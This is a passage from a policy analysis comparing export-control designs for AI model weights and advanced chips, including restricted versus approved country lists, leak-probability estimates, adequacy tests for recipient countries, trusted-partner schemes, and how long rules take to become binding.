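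| June 2026 letter | Two Anthropic models | Any access by a foreign person | No foreign person | At once, for 18 days |
| China's draft catalogue | Weights, code and methods of the largest or best models | Sending them abroad or publishing them, but not API access | Nobody, whatever the country | Only registration so far |
| US rule of November 2026 | Advanced chips | Shipping chips, or renting them to restricted companies | Everyone outside the restricted lists | November 2026 |
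| GDPR | Personal data, perhaps including some weights | Sending it to another organization abroad, or giving access | 16 approved countries and territories, some only in part | May 2018 |
| India's section 16 | Personal data | Transfer abroad | Every country not yet named | May 2027 |
| US Data Security Program | Bulk sensitive data on Americans | Giving access, even through a chatbot | Everyone except six countries and covered persons | April 2025 |

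### Control by item, without a country list

The Chinese draft and the June letter list the items to be controlled and treat every destination alike. Under this third design, unlike a country list, nobody can avoid the controls by sending a model through a third country, because a transfer to Singapore needs the same license as a transfer anywhere else. Governments also can't complain that they are on the wrong list.

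The disadvantages are delay and unpredictability. A Chinese developer with ten foreign customers might have to file ten applications, each of which could take nine working weeks. Exporters would also have to guess which countries the ministry trusted.

A system that requires a license by default needs enough officials to review the applications. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) mentions reports of serious licensing backlogs and heavy staff losses at the Commerce Department. If an agency cannot keep up, case-by-case review amounts to a ban for applicants who cannot wait. Under an approved list, countries left off the list face the same problem.

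### What each default gets wrong

A government that uses a restricted list mostly errs by letting models go to dangerous recipients, while one that uses an approved list mostly errs by refusing harmless ones.

Restricted lists miss recipients in two ways. Officials may not know that a country is dangerous, or may not want to offend it by saying so. A buyer from a listed country can also use an unlisted one, as Chinese companies did when they rented chips in Southeast Asia. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the United States already required licenses for advanced chips in about 40 countries before November 2026, and BIS still had to add five more after it became concerned about diversion there.

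The November rule also shows how an approved list can exclude partner countries. Its chip design provisions give easier treatment to designers based in certain favored countries and Taiwan. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify for "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. Israel is a close American partner, and nothing in the firm's account suggests that BIS had found Israeli chip designers untrustworthy.

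For AI models, exclusion can also weaken a country's defenses. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that a country without access to the best models may still face attackers who use them through ordinary commercial accounts, or who use open-weight models that are almost as good. They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny service in a crisis afterward. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China built theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

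The comparison is only partly convincing. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier models. An excluded country is therefore more likely to adopt a Chinese open-weight model than to build its own equivalent of Galileo. Adopting the Chinese model would cost the country less, but would hardly be a better result for Washington.

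Officials also hear about wrongly blocked sales sooner than wrongly permitted ones. A company that loses a sale complains at once, as does its government, but a recipient that leaks a model has good reason to hide it. Officials therefore face steady pressure to add recipients to approved lists, and they tend to expand restricted lists after a scandal.

### How the chance of a leak grows with the list

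Suppose each country allowed to receive a model's weights has a 1 percent chance of leaking them to a dangerous recipient while the model is still ahead of public ones. If the leaks are independent, the chance that none of *n* countries leaks the weights is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The AI Diffusion Rule's approved list has 18 foreign countries, which puts the chance of at least one leak at about 17 percent. The United Nations has 193 members, and Country Group D:5 has 22 countries according to The Vanguard USA, so a restricted list based on D:5 would leave about 170 countries free to receive the weights. That would raise the chance of at least one leak to about 82 percent.

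The shorter list excludes 152 more countries. Under the same assumptions, only one or two of them would have leaked the model on average. The other 150 or so would have lost access even though they would not have leaked it, but nobody could have known in advance which ones they were.

The risks are probably not independent, because many data centers run the same software. If someone finds a flaw in it, weights in many countries become vulnerable at once. The second row of the table below shows the case where half of each country's risk comes from a common flaw with a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the weights everywhere. The third row shows the case where the risks are independent but there is also a 50 percent chance that the weights leak from the developer's own country.

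| Assumption | 18 countries | 170 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 1 percent each | 17% | 82% |
| Half of the risk from a common flaw | 9% | 58% |
| Independent risks, plus a 50 percent risk at home | 58% | 91% |

Compared with independent flaws, shared flaws make it less likely that any leak occurs but more likely that several occur at once. Weak security at home greatly reduces what either a restricted list or an approved list can achieve.

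The risks probably aren't equal across countries either. A government would presumably approve the safest countries first, so 18 approved countries might be safer than the table suggests. A capable thief would also look for the weakest site instead of trying countries at random, so one poorly secured data center could add more risk than 50 well-secured ones. The number of approved countries would then be a poor guide to the danger.

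For chips, the number of leaks matters more than whether any occur. If each leak loses 1,000 chips, the average loss under the first set of assumptions is 180 chips with 18 countries and 1,700 with 170. Officials who discover the first leak can prevent some later ones. With weights, the first leak can give an adversary the whole model, after which a second leak to the same adversary adds nothing.

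Chips may also become easier to control after export. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that would regularly confirm their status to a trusted authority and shut down if moved without permission. A copied weights file does not depend on its maker in this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that published models are closer to encryption than to centrifuges, and that governments should control the hardware instead. The same argument applies to a closed model once someone has stolen it.

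### What an adequacy test for weights would assess

The European Commission examines a country's laws and courts before approving it to receive personal data. A government approving countries to receive model weights would need a different test, with at least five parts.

The first is the security of storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations, with protection strong enough for another party to verify, but warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to develop. No country could honestly promise protection against every attacker, so a test would have to specify which ones a site can stop, perhaps using RAND's five security levels.

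Secure storage also depends on the buildings and staff involved, not on the country. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that security depends so much on implementation details that general requirements are hard to write, and suggests drawing on national security agencies' expertise. It would make sense to approve individual sites as well as countries. BIS had a program for approving foreign data centers, but Holland & Knight reports that the November rule removed it.

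The second part of the test is whether the recipient country has its own export controls on weights. Without them, a recipient could legally send the model on to another country. Very few countries would meet this condition. The EU's control list has no entry for weights, and the United States has had none since it removed ECCN 4E091.

Rules on onward transfer, the third part, would have to cover models derived from the original, because a recipient can fine-tune it or train a smaller model on its outputs, and either version may keep the ability that worried the exporting government. The rules would also have to apply when a new owner buys the recipient. The warning that chip suppliers must give buyers about later changes of use is a partial precedent. According to National Law Review, suppliers must also tell buyers to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers.

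Fourth, the country would have to admit inspectors. They could check who had opened the weights, how much data had left the servers and whether the number of copies matched the developer's records, but they could not prove that no other copy existed. Surprise visits and records that the operator cannot alter would make it riskier to hide a copy.

Withdrawal of approval is the hardest part to copy from data protection law. When the Court of Justice annulled the approvals of the United States, the rulings affected later transfers of personal data, and new transfers were always being made. But a country that loses its approval for weights already has the model. The developer could keep the decryption keys and refuse to renew them, or the hosting chips could require periodic authorization, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes for chip controls. Neither method works against an operator that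 has already made an unprotected copy, but under either one, an honest operator would lose access unless it was renewed.

The power to withdraw approval still matters for future models. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. A country that would lose much from a downgrade has a reason to guard what it has received.

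### Schemes for trusted partners

The nearest existing example of conditional approval concerns chips. On July 14, 2026, BIS published a rule that moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into Country Group A:5, which it generally reserves for close allies and partners. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that advanced chips still need a license unless the recipient is on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

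The two Emirati companies lose their approval on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). They must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Other private companies can also apply, and BIS will consider their compliance record along with American security and foreign policy interests, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the application process as undefined.

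Named recipients and fixed expiry dates would both suit an adequacy test for weights, but the reasons for choosing the UAE are less suitable. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) lists as reasons the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. An earlier agreement on chips also depended on Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure. That investment may help the United States, but it does not show that a data center in Abu Dhabi can prevent theft.

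The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, takes a different approach by choosing sellers. In a call for proposals, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The main conditions are:

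- An American company that is not the subsidiary of a foreign one must lead the group.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern" or be under the control of one.
- Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. For an open-weight model, an American company that adapts and supports it can satisfy this condition instead.
- At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American, though officials can accept less.
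- The group must describe its security measures and its program for complying with export rules.

In return, the government may promote the package abroad, help with financing and review license applications sooner, though it does not promise to grant them. As an exception, a foreign "national champion" may supply the model or most of the hardware services, but only for a package intended for its own country.

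*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) says the packages could go to "trusted foreign buyers". The call for proposals does not define the term or require a country to pass any test. It also lets a group apply before it has a customer. The program therefore promotes exports to partners, and a buyer's security matters mainly if the sale needs a license.

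Woodward and Rogoyski propose something closer to a guarantee for the buyer. They want governments that depend on foreign models to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access stops. They also want developers to keep cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries connected when other users lose access. This would have spared the UK's AI Security Institute from losing access in June 2026, but the United States could not use it to determine whether weights are safe in Britain.

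No government appears to have published a mutual-recognition scheme for weights, under which each country would accept the other's approvals. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025) describes American plans to coordinate AI export controls with allies, but notes that many of the related trade agreements are nonbinding. The EU and Brazil have recognized each other's data protection standards, which was easier because their laws were already similar, but there are few laws on weights to compare.

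### From announcement to binding force

The intervals between announcement and binding force range from nothing to almost four years:

| Measure | Announced or adopted | Binding | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | None |
| China's interim registration | October 16, 2026 | October 16, 2026 | None |
| November chip rule, new sales | November 15, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Four days |
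| November chip rule, existing data centers | November 15, 2026 | February 17, 2027 | Three months |
| US Data Security Program | January 2025 | April 2025 | Three months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | May 15, 2025, for most duties | Four months, then abandoned |
| GDPR | April 2016 | May 2018 | Two years |
| India's section 16 | August 2023 | May 2027 | Three years and nine months |

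In the table, the count for the November dates starts with BIS's announcement, a day before the rule appeared for public inspection. The count for the Data Security Program starts with the final rule, although the president ordered the program almost a year earlier.

Privacy laws can take effect slowly because companies need time to rewrite contracts, and another year of ordinary data transfers rarely defeats the law's purpose. But a four-day delay before a control on model weights takes effect gives someone who can send the file in 13 minutes as good an opportunity as a four-month delay.

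The type of list affects which changes are urgent. Under a restricted list, transfers to a newly dangerous country remain legal until officials name it. Under an approved list, a newly dangerous country that was never approved already lacks easy access, and officials can take their time adding a safe one. The November rule's power to add countries after consultation within the government is therefore more valuable under a restricted list.

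Exporters can rush to export between a rule's announcement and the date it takes effect. Chinese developers, for example, could publish large models before the revised catalogue took effect. A government could discourage this by applying the final rule to anything published after the announcement, but it would then be penalizing people for something that was legal when they did it.

Customers can stockpile weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained open weights on their own servers, because a foreign supplier or download site can close. This is sensible advice for a country that fears losing access, but a government planning a restriction would want to prevent such stockpiling.

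Officials can ask for voluntary restraint, as they did before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group. A request works immediately and leaves the company formally free to refuse. But customers have no order to challenge, and they may move to competitors that refuse such requests. The arrangement may also last longer than a temporary order would. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

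China's interim registration burdens exporters much less and still informs officials, but a company can send the weights the day after it registers the transfer. A short waiting period after registration, such as the 30 days under the encryption exception, would give officials time to object, though it would also delay transfers that nobody objected to.

Grace periods protect people who have relied on the old rules, but a single period for every kind of transfer makes little sense. The November rule sets different periods for shipments in transit and for existing data centers. For models, a government could immediately block exports of new copies of the weights while giving API customers a month's notice, because the developer can still cut off those customers later but cannot recover exported weights. This approach would not have suited the June order, because the department was worried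 about use through the API. In such a case, officials could suspend anonymous accounts and let verified customers continue.

In November, BIS put its rule into effect before taking public comment. According to National Law Review, comments are due by January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. This procedure prevents a rush to act before the rule applies and still lets companies point out mistakes, though they must comply with the rule as written in the meantime. A letter like the one in June doesn't give companies a comment period.

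Acting quickly would compromise due process less if developers knew beforehand what would trigger a restriction. Hoefer observes that the government already tests frontier models but has no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions. He also acknowledges the case for acting early, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. With a published standard, officials could still order an immediate stop when a model crossed a threshold, then explain the decision within a week and let the order lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it through a public process.

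The deadline for the government to explain an order would matter most. The June order lasted only 18 days, so it would have ended before a 30-day deadline. Under a one-week deadline, Anthropic and its customers would have had the government's reasons by June 19, four days before Legion LegalTech filed its lawsuit.
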